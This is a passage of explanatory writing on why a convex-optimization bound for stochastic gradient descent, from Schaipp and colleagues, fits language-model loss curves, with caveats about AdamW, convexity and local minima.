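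This agreement does not show that the loss is convex. The theorem gives only an upper limit and concerns stochastic gradient descent, while the language models were trained with AdamW. The theorem also assumes convexity in the parameters, which does not follow from convexity in the outputs. Schaipp and colleagues say that they cannot yet explain why the theory fits so well.

One possibility is that the loss is close to convex in the region that training passes through. In the slope example, the loss along a = b = t, ½(t² − 1)², curves downwards for t between 0 and 0.58 and upwards beyond that. A run that starts at t = 0.1 is therefore in a convex part of this curve during its later stages.

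The agreement also does not rule out bad local minima. The bound measures the loss relative to the comparison point, which Schaipp and colleagues allow to be a local minimum near the start. A run that ends in a bad local minimum could therefore produce a loss curve with the same shape but higher values.
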